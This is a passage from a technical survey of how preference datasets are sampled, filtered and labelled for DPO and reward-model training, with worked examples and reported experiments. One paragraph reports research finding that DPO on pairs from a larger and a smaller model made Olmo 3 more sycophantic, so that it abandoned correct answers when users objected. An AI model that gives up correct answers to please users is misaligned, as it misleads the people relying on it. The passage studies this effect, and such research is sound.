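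The reason is that labels understate strong preferences. When $\kappa = 4.6$, a user who gives one response a utility of 1 and another 0 picks the worse one only 1% of the time. Suppose 2.3% of users give response A a utility of 1 and every other response 0, while the remaining users give A 0 and every other response 0.01. A then wins half of its comparisons, so it can't be distinguished from the other responses using the labels. But its average utility is 2.3 times theirs, which matches the value of $D$.

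DPO's guarantee depends on how the builder samples pairs and on how far the policy can move from the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues compare it with Nash learning from human feedback, the method of Munos and colleagues, which looks for a policy that no other allowed policy beats more than half the time. For large $\kappa$, the worst cases are:

| | DPO | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws, no KL limit | between $\kappa$ and $\kappa^2/4$ | $\kappa/2$ |
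| Independent draws, KL limit | can grow exponentially with $\kappa$ | $\kappa/2$ |
| Correlated pairs, KL limit | no bound | $\kappa/2$ |

Without a KL limit, the upper bound for DPO is $D^2$ for every $\mu$, or about 5.5 when $\kappa = 4.6$. Sampling can change which response wins, but if the draws are independent, it can't make the loss worse than this bound.

The exponential case combines a KL limit with a sampling distribution very different from the reference policy. There are three responses, A, B and C. The reference policy almost never produces C, so in practice training can only move probability between A and B, but the dataset consists mostly of C. A majority of users give C a utility of 1, A a utility of $1/\kappa$ and B a utility of 0, while a small minority likes only B. Both A and B usually lose to C, but B can lose slightly less often because its few supporters like it so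 strongly. DPO then ranks B above A, although A is much better for the average user.

With $\kappa = 4.6$ and a minority of 4%, A's average utility is 0.21 and B's is 0.04, so DPO could lose about four-fifths of the achievable utility. This loss requires C to make up more than 98% of the sampled responses. With a 10% minority, C needs to make up only 82%, and the loss is about half. Few builders would sample this unevenly on purpose, but a dataset full of responses that the reference policy rarely produces has the same structure. Whether DPO has a better guarantee when $\mu$ equals the reference policy is an open question.

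These are worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, simulated comparisons from people's ratings of four coffees. Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 for the worst-served group, and a version that could serve different groups different coffees cut this to 1.08.

### What anonymous labels cannot reveal

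Shirali and colleagues argue that a single policy for a mixed population should maximize users' average reward. They prove that, under weak conditions, any rule for combining rewards must be a weighted sum, because the absolute level of anyone's reward can't be determined from comparisons. The natural choice is to weight everyone equally, which gives the average.

They also prove that no method can reliably learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous labels. In one of their examples, 90% of users slightly prefer response 2 to response 1, by a reward gap of 0.5, and the other 10% find response 2 offensive and rate it 10.5 lower. Response 2 wins 56% of comparisons but has a lower average reward. A population in which everyone mildly prefers response 2 could produce the same labels.

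Extra information about annotators can help, but DPO-style losses use it inefficiently. Shirali and colleagues show that if every type of user labels every pair, a modified DPO loss can find the best policy by keeping only the pairs on which all types agree. They also prove that with more than three types, every loss of this kind that finds the best policy must discard the pairs on which types disagree. They tested the modified loss on Llama-3-8B with three simulated types of user who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. It matched the average reward on 71.7% of test pairs, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO. However, they resampled the labels for each pair until all types agreed, so the comparison doesn't account for the labels lost by discarding disagreements. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) shows that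 recording how long each person takes to choose can make the average preference identifiable even when annotators are anonymous.

Shirali and colleagues tested how often sampling matters for real opinions by estimating the rewards of Democrats, Republicans and others from 1,519 multiple-choice questions in Pew surveys. Some change from uniform sampling of the answers would alter the Borda ranking for 20% of the questions and the winner for 9%. In half of the cases where the ranking could change, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough to change it. Survey answers are only a rough substitute for chatbot responses, and dividing people only by party hides much of their disagreement.

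It is hard to tell from disagreement rates how much annotators' preferences differ. According to *Whose Gold?* (2026), two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the comparisons in MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 response pairs. But two people with identical rewards would also disagree half the time about two equally good responses.

### When people see different responses

So far, every annotator has had the same chance of seeing each pair. If that chance varies by annotator, even a direct comparison of two responses can give the wrong odds.

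In the earlier example, if the 40% of annotators who prefer B are three times as likely to receive this pair as the 60% who prefer A, they supply two-thirds of the labels, and B wins 67% of the time. With only these two responses, the data fit Bradley-Terry perfectly, so neither more data nor a more flexible model would reveal the error. The selection isn't blind in the earlier sense, because the pair is more likely to enter the dataset when the annotator will choose B.

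Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021) show in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* that observed choices match the population average if the options people see don't depend on who they are, or if everyone has the same preferences. Otherwise, observed choices can differ from that average, a problem they call choice set confounding.

In one example, a quarter of people are cat people, who choose a dog over a cat 25% of the time, and the rest are dog people, who choose the dog 75% of the time. Nobody chooses a fish. Cat people are usually offered only a cat and a dog, while dog people are usually offered a fish as well. As a result, 50% of people offered two animals choose the dog, compared with 70% of those offered three. Across the whole population, 62.5% would choose the dog with or without a fish on offer, but an analyst might conclude from the data that the fish makes dogs more attractive.

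Tomlinson and colleagues found a similar pattern in surveys of how San Francisco residents travel. Among commuters who could drive alone, share a car or take transit, 72% drove alone, compared with 83% of those who could also cycle. In any mixture of logit choosers who all see the same sets, adding an option cannot make another option more popular. But the people who prepared the data had inferred each person's options from their circumstances, including driving, for example, only for people with a license and a car in the household. Once Tomlinson and colleagues controlled for personal characteristics, letting the available options influence preferences no longer improved the model's fit significantly.

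### Correcting for who saw what

Their main correction is inverse-probability weighting. If person $n$ has recorded characteristics $z_n$, sees the options $C_n$ and chooses $i_n$, the analyst maximizes

$$\sum_n \frac{1}{\Pr(C_n \mid z_n)} \ln P_\theta(i_n \mid C_n).$$

In the example with A and B, each label from the 40% group gets a third of the weight of a label from the 60% group, which restores A's 60% win rate. Manski and Lerman weighted people by what they chose, whereas these weights depend on what people saw. (They also differ from importance weights on responses, which make up for the source of the text instead of the audience.)

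The correction needs two assumptions. Every kind of person must have some chance of seeing every set of options, so weighting would fail if the 40% group never saw A against B. The recorded characteristics must also explain any link between people and the options they see. That is plausible when a recommender system picks the options and the analyst has the same information as the system, but much less plausible when people find their own options by browsing. In practice, the analyst also needs a good estimate of the probability that each kind of person sees each set of options.

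An alternative is to include the personal characteristics in the preference model. The characteristics must then capture all the relevant differences in people's tastes, a requirement that Tomlinson and colleagues consider harder to satisfy.

They applied the weights to hotel searches on Expedia, where the data included details such as the number of children in the party but little about taste. After weighting, high prices appeared to put people off much less. This makes sense if Expedia already shows people hotels that suit them, leaving price as the main remaining difference. But the result depends on a rough model of which hotels each customer saw, and they had no data on what the same customers would have chosen from random hotels. In simulations, where they could test this kind of prediction, weighting improved predictions for random sets of options in models that had no information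 about the chooser.

### Users who write the prompts they judge

Chatbot users often write a prompt and then choose between two answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, use causal inference to analyze this, treating the prompt and both responses as the treatment and the label as the outcome. Doctors, for instance, tend to ask specialized questions, get answers full of jargon and like them. A model could wrongly attribute this preference to everyone who asks medical questions, rather than to doctors.

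This may do little harm if the same people keep asking each kind of question after deployment, but it becomes a problem when a patient asks the kind of question that doctors usually ask.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar list three conditions that together allow a model to predict how people would judge pairs they haven't seen:

- **Consistency.** The recorded label is the one that the person would give to that prompt and pair.
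- **Unconfoundedness.** Nothing unrecorded affects both which texts people see and how they judge them.
- **Positivity.** Every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of appearing.

Positivity cannot realistically hold for whole texts, because almost every text is unique. A weaker condition on features such as tone, length and accuracy can replace it. Every combination of the features that matter must have some chance of appearing, and the model must be able to recognize those features.

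One of their experiments tested how well a reward model learns when features usually appear together. They took UltraFeedback's scores for truthfulness and instruction-following, defined a reward that gave instruction-following three times the weight, and varied the correlation between the two scores in the training data. The reward model's accuracy hardly changed on test data with the same correlation as the training data. On test data where the correlation was negative, accuracy fell from 64.5% after training on uncorrelated scores to 57.8% after training on scores with a correlation of 0.9. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63.

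Another experiment tested confounding directly, using HH-RLHF, a dataset with separate sets of prompts for judging helpfulness and harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues had added synthetic labels so that every pair was judged on both criteria. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar varied how often the type of prompt matched the labeler's criterion, from 50%, where the two are unrelated, to 100%, as in the original dataset. They then trained reward models that took the labeler's criterion as an input.

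When the criterion matched the prompt type 100% of the time, every model did well on the combinations of the two seen in training but scored below 55% on the others, such as judging the helpfulness of responses to prompts written to provoke harm. Accuracy on these unseen combinations improved as the match weakened. A model that used the same text features for both criteria did better than one that took the criterion as an extra input. Training the features not to reveal the criterion helped further, especially when confounding was strong.

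These models had information about what each person was trying to judge, which real datasets rarely record. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend assigning prompts and responses at random to a representative group of annotators. PRISM, the source of the South African president example, instead gives each conversation to a single participant. *Whose Gold?* points out that no two participants rate the same item, so comparing their labels directly cannot separate differences between people from differences between conversations.

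## Pairs chosen or labelled with knowledge of the winner

If a builder decides which labelled comparisons to keep based on which response won, the dataset is an endogenously stratified sample, like a survey of how people commute that interviews them at the bus station. The dataset's labels no longer show how often people prefer each response.

### How selection on the label shifts the odds

Let $s_1$ be the probability that the builder keeps a pair when $y_1$ wins, and $s_2$ the probability when $y_2$ wins. A fraction $p^* s_1$ of the comparisons enter the dataset as wins for $y_1$ and a fraction $(1-p^*)s_2$ as wins for $y_2$. Dividing one by the other and taking logs gives

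$$\ln\frac{\Pr(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, \text{kept})}{\Pr(y_2 \succ y_1 \mid x, \text{kept})} = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) + \ln\frac{s_1}{s_2}.$$

Only the ratio of the two keeping probabilities affects the odds. Discarding 90% of the pairs at random doesn't change the odds, but discarding a few of one side's wins does, and collecting more data in the same way doesn't correct the error.

The Bradley-Terry regression has no intercept to absorb the last term, so the fitted rewards absorb it. If the term equals a number attached to $y_1$ minus a number attached to $y_2$, the data still fit Bradley-Terry perfectly but with the wrong rewards, so no goodness-of-fit test can detect the selection. Otherwise the model is misspecified, and the fitted rewards also depend on which pairs the builder compared most often.

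### Keeping only unanimous pairs

Dataset builders sometimes send each pair to several annotators and keep it only if all of them choose the same response. If $k$ annotators choose independently, they all pick $y_1$ with probability $(p^*)^k$ and all pick $y_2$ with probability $(1-p^*)^k$, so the log odds among the kept pairs are $k$ times the true log odds. With three annotators and $p^* = 0.7$, these probabilities are 34.3% and 2.7%, so $y_1$ wins 92.7% of the kept pairs.

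The selection rule gives the same answer. If the first annotator's choice is the label, the other two both agree with probability 0.49 when that choice is A and 0.09 when it is B. Selecting on their agreement therefore adds $\ln(0.49/0.09) = 1.69$ to the original log odds of 0.85.

The unanimity filter makes every reward gap three times too large. DPO sets how far the policy moves by dividing the reward gap by $\beta$, so an unrestricted fit behaves as if $\beta$ were a third as large. In the opening example, annotators prefer A three times in four, but the reference policy produces B four times as often. DPO with $\beta = 1$ then gives a policy that produces A 43% of the time without the filter and 87% of the time with it.

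A developer who picks $\beta$ by testing the trained model will mostly undo a uniform stretch like this. The stretch is a bigger problem when the filter applies to only part of the dataset. If three annotators have to agree on each safety pair but each chat pair has only one label, the model learns safety preferences as though people held them three times as strongly. The filter also reduces minorities' share of the labels. If the 30% who chose B always want B, they supply 30% of the original labels but only 7% of those left after filtering.

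Majority voting keeps every pair but also distorts the odds. It turns a 70% preference into 78.4% and a 90% preference into 97.2%, which multiplies the log odds by 1.52 and 1.61 respectively. Because the multiplier isn't constant, the result no longer fits Bradley-Terry exactly. Entering each annotator's vote as a separate label avoids both problems.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) describe a real filter of this kind in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Three to five annotators scored most pairs from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and could not choose 0. The team took the three most similar scores for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs on which those scores differed by more than two points. They averaged the three scores, rounded the result, and also dropped the pairs that came out at 0 (22% of the samples), which left 7,118 pairs.

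Together, these steps keep a pair exactly when its three closest scores agree about the winner. Scores that disagree can pass the first filter only if each is −1 or 1, and then their average rounds to 0 and the second filter removes them. For a pair with exactly three annotators, the rule requires unanimity, so a 70% preference becomes 92.7%. With four or five annotators the rule is looser, because the remaining scores don't have to agree.

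Wang and colleagues report that agreement between annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, rose from 0.489 to 0.878 after filtering, and take this as a sign of reliable data. But selecting pairs on agreement raises measured agreement even if the labels are no more accurate.

The reward models trained on this data were tested on RewardBench, which checks only whether a model scores the better response higher. Multiplying every reward by three wouldn't change the result, so a good result doesn't show that the filter would be harmless in DPO.

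Wang and colleagues also tried multiplying each pair's loss by the strength of the preference, from 1 to 3, which they compare to sampling the strong preferences repeatedly. The RewardBench score rose from 91.5 to 92.7. This weighting is also label-dependent selection. If A's wins have an average strength of 2 and B's wins 1.2, the weights add $\ln(2/1.2) = 0.51$ to the log odds, and a 70% preference for A becomes 80%. The shift may be useful here, because ordinary labels don't record how strongly people feel.

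### Favoring one source's wins

Suppose a dataset builder compares responses from two models, A and B, and keeps every win by A but only a quarter of the wins by B. This shifts the log odds by $\ln 4 = 1.386$ in A's favor. When two responses are equally good, A's response now wins 80% of the kept comparisons instead of 50%.

A regression with a constant for each source would absorb the 1.386 in that constant without changing the other estimates. DPO has no such constant, because nothing in the policy's input shows which model wrote a response. A policy flexible enough to give each text its own probability will add 1.386 to the reward of each of A's texts. With $\beta = 0.1$, that multiplies their odds against B's texts by $4^{10}$, about a million.

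A less flexible policy has to rely on features that are more common in one source than in the other. Suppose people are indifferent among all the responses, and A's response is longer in 80% of pairs. The longer response then wins $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 68\%$ of the kept comparisons. If length is the only feature the policy can use, DPO fits a reward gap of $\ln(0.68/0.32) = 0.75$ in favor of longer responses, although nobody cares about length. If A's response were longer in only half the pairs, length would not indicate the source, and the gap would be zero.

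Counting each of B's remaining wins four times would correct this, just as Manski and Lerman's weights correct a choice-based sample. The builder has to know what fraction of pairs was kept for each winner, and weighting can't help if one of those fractions is zero.

Filtering only one response in each pair is sometimes useful. The *Olmo 3* developers filtered only the winning responses for mentions of other developers' models because they thought a flawed losing response might provide a useful contrast. Such mentions can then appear only in losing responses, so training teaches the model to avoid them, presumably as the developers intended.

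### Margin filters and best-versus-worst pairs

Many dataset builders keep only pairs whose scores are far apart. Whether this biases the labels depends on where the scores come from.

Suppose a judge scores both responses with some random error, and the higher score determines the winner. The error follows a normal distribution, and A wins 70% of the time. The builder could filter the pairs in several ways:

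| Rule for keeping a pair | A's share of wins among kept pairs |
|---|---|
| Keep everything | 70% |
| A separate, independent scoring shows a wide gap in either direction | 70% |
| A second, equally accurate judge picks the same winner | 84% |
| The score that set the label shows a gap of more than one standard deviation of the error | 83% |
| The score that set the label shows a gap of more than two standard deviations | 92% |

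When the same score sets both the margin and the label, filtering for wide margins favors the likely winner. If response A is better than response B, B can win only if the score's error outweighs A's real advantage, and it can win by a wide margin only if the error is larger still. A dataset builder can avoid this bias by scoring every pair twice, using one score for the filter and the other for the label. The filter still selects pairs with large differences in quality, but its margin is independent of the label's error, so the odds within each pair stay correct. The filter must use only the size of the margin, not which response it favors. If it keeps only pairs on which the two scores agree, it becomes an agreement filter.

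In best-versus-worst pairs, like those Huang and Goyal built from five responses per prompt, the scores determine which two responses are compared as well as which is labelled the winner. Suppose true quality and the judge's error are normally distributed across responses with equal variance. If the builder draws two responses at random and labels the higher-scoring one the winner, that response is truly better 75% of the time. If the builder draws five and pairs the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring, the labelled winner is truly better about 92% of the time.

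Best-versus-worst selection is an improvement, but it doubles the average gap in the judge's error between winner and loser along with the gap in quality. A reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time, so its errors depend consistently on the text, and DPO can learn them. If the judge overrates long answers, best-versus-worst selection strengthens the signal for length as much as the signal for quality.

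In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) filtered public preference data on a much larger scale, curating 26 million pairs from a pool of 40 million. One of their filters kept a pair only if its recorded winner was preferred both by a reward model trained on human-verified labels and by either a group of language-model judges or their best reward model at the time.

A filter like this nearly replaces the original labels with the reward model's preferences. If people prefer A to B 60% of the time and the reward model prefers A, only comparisons that A won can stay in the dataset. The original annotators still influence which pairs are kept, but no longer how often each response wins within a pair.

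On an early version of the data, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the model trained on the initial seed set, while adding curated pairs brought steady gains. Putting discarded pairs back with their labels reversed helped further, which suggests that the curators' judgments were more accurate than many of the original labels. In one round, curation by language-model judges alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 for human curation. As with HelpSteer2-Preference, the benchmarks measured how well reward models rank responses, which is only weak evidence of whether the reward gaps are the right size for DPO.

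### Always labelling one source the winner

A builder can also skip the judging and always label one source the winner. Call the sources C, for chosen, and R, for rejected, and let $p_C$ and $p_R$ be their probabilities of producing a given response. The pair $\{y_1, y_2\}$ appears with $y_1$ as the winner when C produces $y_1$ and R produces $y_2$, and with $y_2$ as the winner when it happens the other way round. The odds that $y_1$ is the winner are

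$$\frac{p_C(y_1 \mid x)\,p_R(y_2 \mid x)}{p_C(y_2 \mid x)\,p_R(y_1 \mid x)}.$$

This is exactly what Bradley-Terry predicts if the reward of a response is

$$r(x,y) = \ln\frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)}.$$

The fitted reward measures how much more typical a response is of C than of R, and has no term for quality. If the builder had asked a judge to label the pairs and then discarded every pair that R won, the fitted reward would be the judge's reward plus this log ratio.

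The result matches the theorem of Pukdee and colleagues mentioned earlier, which requires C and R to write their responses independently. Pukdee and colleagues warn that Bradley-Terry may not fit otherwise, for example if the builder edits each losing response to make the winning one.

Substituting this reward into the formula for DPO's optimal policy gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

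If the reference policy is R and $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy is C, so DPO imitates C. Otherwise, the policy starts from the reference policy and moves in the direction from R to C.

For example, suppose C checks its arithmetic in 60% of responses, R in 40% and the reference policy in 80%, and the responses don't differ in any other way. Imitating C would lower the rate to 60%. DPO instead multiplies the odds of checking by $2.25^{1/\beta}$, which raises the rate to 90% when $\beta = 1$. The model improves by learning from two sources that both check less often than it does. But if the 60% and 40% were the rates of a pointless habit, such as ending with a cheerful question, DPO would multiply the odds of that habit by the same factor.

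*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* uses the same log ratio to explain why Olmo 3 became more sycophantic. The paper measures sycophancy by how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. Qwen3 32B, which wrote the winning responses, did this 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, which wrote the losing ones. DPO on those pairs raised the rate from about 12% to 35%. With the labels reversed, the rate fell to 0.6%. Supervised fine-tuning on the winning responses raised the rate much less than DPO did.

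Across 15 models trained on different same-family pairs, the log ratio of the two sources' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's sycophancy rate. But larger models tend to be more sycophantic, so this correlation can't fully separate the effect of the sources' sycophancy from the effect of the gap in their size or ability.

Surprisingly, almost nothing in the data looked like the behavior. Only 4% of the examples in the full DPO dataset had more than one turn. A judge found that 5.9% of winning responses and 6.4% of losing ones endorsed the user's stance, and when exactly one response accepted a false premise, that response won only 10.6% of the time. Removing the 60,000 pairs most closely associated with the behavior didn't reduce it.

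The density-ratio formula describes what DPO learns about the kinds of responses in the dataset. It doesn't explain why a model that learns to sound more like Qwen3 32B on ordinary prompts also gives in like Qwen3 32B when challenged. The link between the two must come from how the network generalizes.

### Delta learning

The Olmo 3 dataset follows a recipe from Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They propose that a model can improve by learning from the difference in quality between two responses, even when neither is better than what the model already produces.

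Their simplest test counted bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct produced an average of 5.9 per response. Supervised fine-tuning on responses with three headings lowered this to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred a response with three headings to one with two raised it to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. Training with the labels reversed lowered it to 1.1, and training on pairs with three headings in both responses left it nearly unchanged at 6.1. When the two sources differed, DPO moved the heading count in the direction of the difference and far beyond the count in either source, as the density-ratio formula suggests it should.

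Geng and colleagues ran a more practical experiment on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had finished supervised fine-tuning. They took the winning responses from Qwen 2.5 3B and the losing ones from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. DPO on these pairs raised the model's average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 preference data, which had responses from much larger models and labels from GPT-4o, gave 63.0.

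GPT-4o relabelled the same Qwen pairs and agreed with the size-based label 80.5% of the time. Training on its labels gave a score of 62.9. This is the cleanest evidence on source-fixed labels, since only the labels changed, and by this measure using source-fixed labels did not lower the score.

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, got a similar result in mathematics. They trained Nemotron-8B on pairs of solutions, always labelling s1-7B's as better than s1-3B's without checking any answers. The model did about as well as when they used solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 and labelled them by whether the answer was correct.

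*Olmo 3* applied the recipe to a reasoning model. On a 7-billion-parameter development version, more supervised fine-tuning on the Qwen3 32B responses cut the average over ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. In a separate test, the advantage lasted through reinforcement learning, the next stage of training, which reached 74.1 after DPO and 71.9 without it. *Olmo 3* explains that it did not use a judge because there were too few open reasoning models to build a varied pool of responses.

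### Why biased pairs can still improve a model

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their hypothesis for a simple classifier. Inputs $x$ follow a symmetric normal distribution, and a model with direction $\theta$ labels an input 1 if $\langle\theta, x\rangle \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise. The correct direction is $\theta^*$, and a model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its direction and $\theta^*$. Two teachers label each input, and training makes the student model more likely to give the better teacher's label $y_c$ and less likely to give the worse teacher's label $y_r$.

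Each input moves the student by an amount proportional to $(y_c - y_r)\,x$. This is zero whenever the teachers agree, so the student learns only from their disagreements. The average movement over inputs points along $u_c - u_r$, where $u_c$ and $u_r$ are the teachers' directions scaled to length one. The component of this vector along $\theta^*$ is the difference between the teachers' cosine similarities to $\theta^*$, which is positive whenever the first teacher is better, even if both teachers are much worse than the student.

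The rest of the vector consists of differences between the teachers' errors, and it doesn't average out with more data. Geng and colleagues show that in high dimensions this part is usually almost perpendicular to the student's own errors, so a limited amount of training does more good than harm. Training too long turns the student towards $u_c - u_r$ itself, which may be a poor classifier. This fits the Olmo team's experience that early stopping was important.

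A pair of teachers can improve a student more when they share most of their errors. In a worked example, the student has 79.5% accuracy, the teachers have 67% and 60%, and the student's errors are unrelated to either teacher's. If the teachers' errors are also unrelated to each other, the student gains only 0.1 percentage points, even when training stops at the best possible moment. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the shared part cancels in the difference between the teachers, and the gain at the best stopping point is 0.9 points. That may be one reason to take both teachers from the same model family, as Geng and colleagues did.

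A dataset with the wrong preference odds can still be useful, provided that its labels favour better responses on average and the other differences between the sources are small, or at least unrelated to the student's existing errors. Neither condition requires the fitted reward to equal anyone's true reward.

### When source-fixed pairs fail

If the two sources are about equally good, most of the differences between them will be irrelevant to quality. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Results improved as the average quality gap grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then leveled off. Only two pairings made the student worse than before. They paired winning responses from the 72B model with losing responses from the 32B or 14B model. The team suspects DPO pushed the student away from losing responses that were much better than its own.

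Taking both responses from the same model family doesn't guarantee useful pairs either. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports that pairs from the 7B and 3B versions of ZeroSearch lowered Qwen3-8B's F1 score by 1.3 points on MuSiQue, a question-answering benchmark. The paper suggests this happened because the two versions had trained on tasks of different difficulty and so differed in more than ability. The reliability of size-based labels also varied by task. Among pairs in which only one response exactly matched the reference answer, the label agreed with the reference 85–89% of the time on agentic tasks but only about 67% of the time on reasoning tasks.

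Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, make the most direct case against using a single pair of sources. They ask how well a superficial feature, such as the use of bullet points, predicts the label. If C's responses have the feature with probability $p_C$ and R's with probability $p_R$, a classifier that sees only the feature picks the winner with accuracy

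$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_C - p_R|.$$

With rates of 80% and 20%, the accuracy is 80%. The overall rates can also hide the problem. If C uses bullet points much more often than R in mathematics, and R uses them more often by the same margin in coding, bullet points seem useless for predicting the label across the whole dataset but predict it well within each subject.

In their data, the winning response was longer in 82% of pairs from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B, compared with 55% in a dataset with many source models and a language-model judge. Olmo 2 pairs showed almost no difference in length. But on grade-school mathematics problems, a classifier given only formatting could still distinguish winners from losers, with an area under the ROC curve (the chance of scoring a random winner above a random loser) of 83% and 100% for the two source pairs they examined.

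Curci and colleagues then trained OLMo2-1B-SFT on both kinds of data. The judged dataset raised its average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while single-pair datasets lowered it by 0.1 on average. Across their experiments, policies trained on single-pair data learned to rank their training pairs much more accurately than policies trained on judged data did, which the team interprets as a sign that they exploited shortcuts. This interpretation depends on the quality gap within pairs being the same in both kinds of data, but the responses came from different models, so some pairs may have been easier to rank.

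These results are hard to reconcile with those of Geng and colleagues, whose recipe also matched the judged data on OLMo-2-7B-SFT (55.0 against 54.8). The two sets of experiments differed in student size and in sources, but neither isolates the cause.

The narrow choice of sources may matter more than the lack of a judge. Adding a judge to a single pair of sources removes little of the shortcut. If the judge agrees with the source label 80.5% of the time regardless of formatting, a feature found in 80% of one source's responses and 20% of the other's still predicts the judge's choice 68% of the time. Curci and colleagues varied the sources without adding a judge, drawing responses from nine models and picking winners by the models' benchmark rankings. Compared with single pairs, the average gain rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points for Gemma2-2B and from 0.6 to 1.5 for Qwen2-1.5B, but didn't improve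 for Mistral-7B. All of these gains were well below those from the judged data, so using more sources solves only part of the problem.

Small benchmark gains are weak evidence that a dataset's labels are right. Lee and colleagues also trained Nemotron-8B on pairs of solutions from Nemotron-4B. Preferring correct solutions to incorrect ones raised its mathematics score from about 71% to 73%, but preferring incorrect solutions to correct ones also raised it. At the start of DPO, reversing every label reverses the update, so the labels' information about correctness can't explain both gains. Chance, or some effect of DPO that doesn't depend on the labels, must explain part of them.

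Their most useful result for builders comes from pairs in which s1-32B's solution was always labelled the winner over s1-3B's. A judge rated both solutions, and they kept the pairs in which the winner's rating exceeded the loser's by the most. Training on 5,000 of these pairs matched or beat training on all 16,500. This is selection with knowledge of the winner, since it discards pairs in which the judge rated the smaller model's solution higher. It helps here because the original labels didn't depend on how good each solution was.

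## Why it can matter that pairs come from the model being trained

Even when preferences follow Bradley-Terry, DPO's solution is independent of the sampling distribution only with unlimited data. With a finite dataset, the source of the responses affects how accurately DPO learns each response's reward. Accuracy matters most for the responses the trained model will end up giving, and comparing responses sampled from that model is a direct way to learn their rewards.

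### Global and local coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, measure coverage by how much more often a policy produces a response than the dataset's source does. Global coverage holds with constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ if, for every policy $\pi$, prompt $x$ and response $y$,

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}}.$$

A policy could give the same response every time, so $\mu$ has to produce every possible response with probability at least $1/C_{\text{glo}}$. This means $C_{\text{glo}}$ is at least the number of possible responses, which is extremely large for a language model.

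Local coverage requires the same bound only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference policy is at most some $\varepsilon$. Song and colleagues assume that the responses come from the reference policy. No policy with a finite KL divergence can produce a response that the reference policy never produces, so the dataset doesn't need to contain such responses. The local constant can still be large. If the reference policy produces a response once in a million times, a policy with a KL divergence of 1 can produce it 9.5% of the time, which is a ratio of 95,000.

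DPO needs the global condition, as a small example shows. Suppose the reference policy produces A and B half the time each and never produces C, and people like A and B equally. The best policy is then the reference policy. But a policy that produces A and B 45% of the time each and C 10% of the time has exactly the same DPO loss, because the ratio of A to B hasn't changed. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite, but the loss doesn't reflect this because DPO computes the penalty only on responses in the dataset. Song and colleagues prove that this failure can occur even if the implicit reward is nearly correct, in absolute terms, on everything the reference policy produces.

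Reinforcement learning would penalize C because it measures the KL penalty on the policy's own responses. Song and colleagues show that the local condition is therefore enough for reinforcement learning if the learned reward is bounded. If $\varepsilon_r$ is the mean squared error of the reward on the reference policy's responses, the shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon_r}$ for DPO and $C_{\text{loc}}\sqrt{\varepsilon_r}$ for reinforcement learning, where $C_{\text{loc}}$ is the local constant.

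Their online method still learns its reward from a fixed set of pairs, so the theorem supports sampling from the model to compute the penalty, which needs no new labels. They tested this by adding such a penalty to DPO. On TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, the penalty raised a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut its KL divergence from 69 to 49. At these divergences the local condition is also very demanding, because a policy with a KL divergence of 49 could always give a response that the reference policy produces with probability $e^{-49}$.

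### Responses that appear in no pair

According to a theorem in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, a step of gradient descent on the DPO loss doesn't change the probability of a response that appears in no pair, however good the response is. The theorem covers one prompt at a time, assumes that labels follow Bradley-Terry, and in effect gives every response its own independent log probability.

That last assumption can't hold exactly, because probabilities have to sum to one. Suppose a policy produces A 10% of the time, B 60% and C 30%, with a separate adjustable score for each, and the dataset contains only pairs in which A beats B. A training step that raises A's score by 0.5 and lowers B's by the same amount increases C's probability from 30% to 36%. If A had started at 60% and B at 10%, the same step would have reduced C's probability to 22%. Neither change reflects how good C is, because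 the dataset contains no comparisons involving C.

A lemma in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* shows, without assuming independence, that the loss doesn't depend on how much total probability the policy gives to unseen responses or how it divides that probability among them. The loss is flat in a similar way when the comparison graph is disconnected.

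In practice, a language model's shared parameters affect unseen responses. The same paper reports training a model for one step on a single pair. The winner became more likely and the loser less likely. Most other responses hardly changed, but one similar in meaning to the winner also became noticeably more likely. With many pairs in the batch, these side effects made many winning responses less likely. Song and colleagues prove that this kind of generalization can help DPO find good responses missing from the data, whereas a policy with a separate parameter for each response may make bad ones more likely. Whether unseen responses improve therefore depends on the network, because the loss does not constrain them.

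### How often a response appears and how fast it changes

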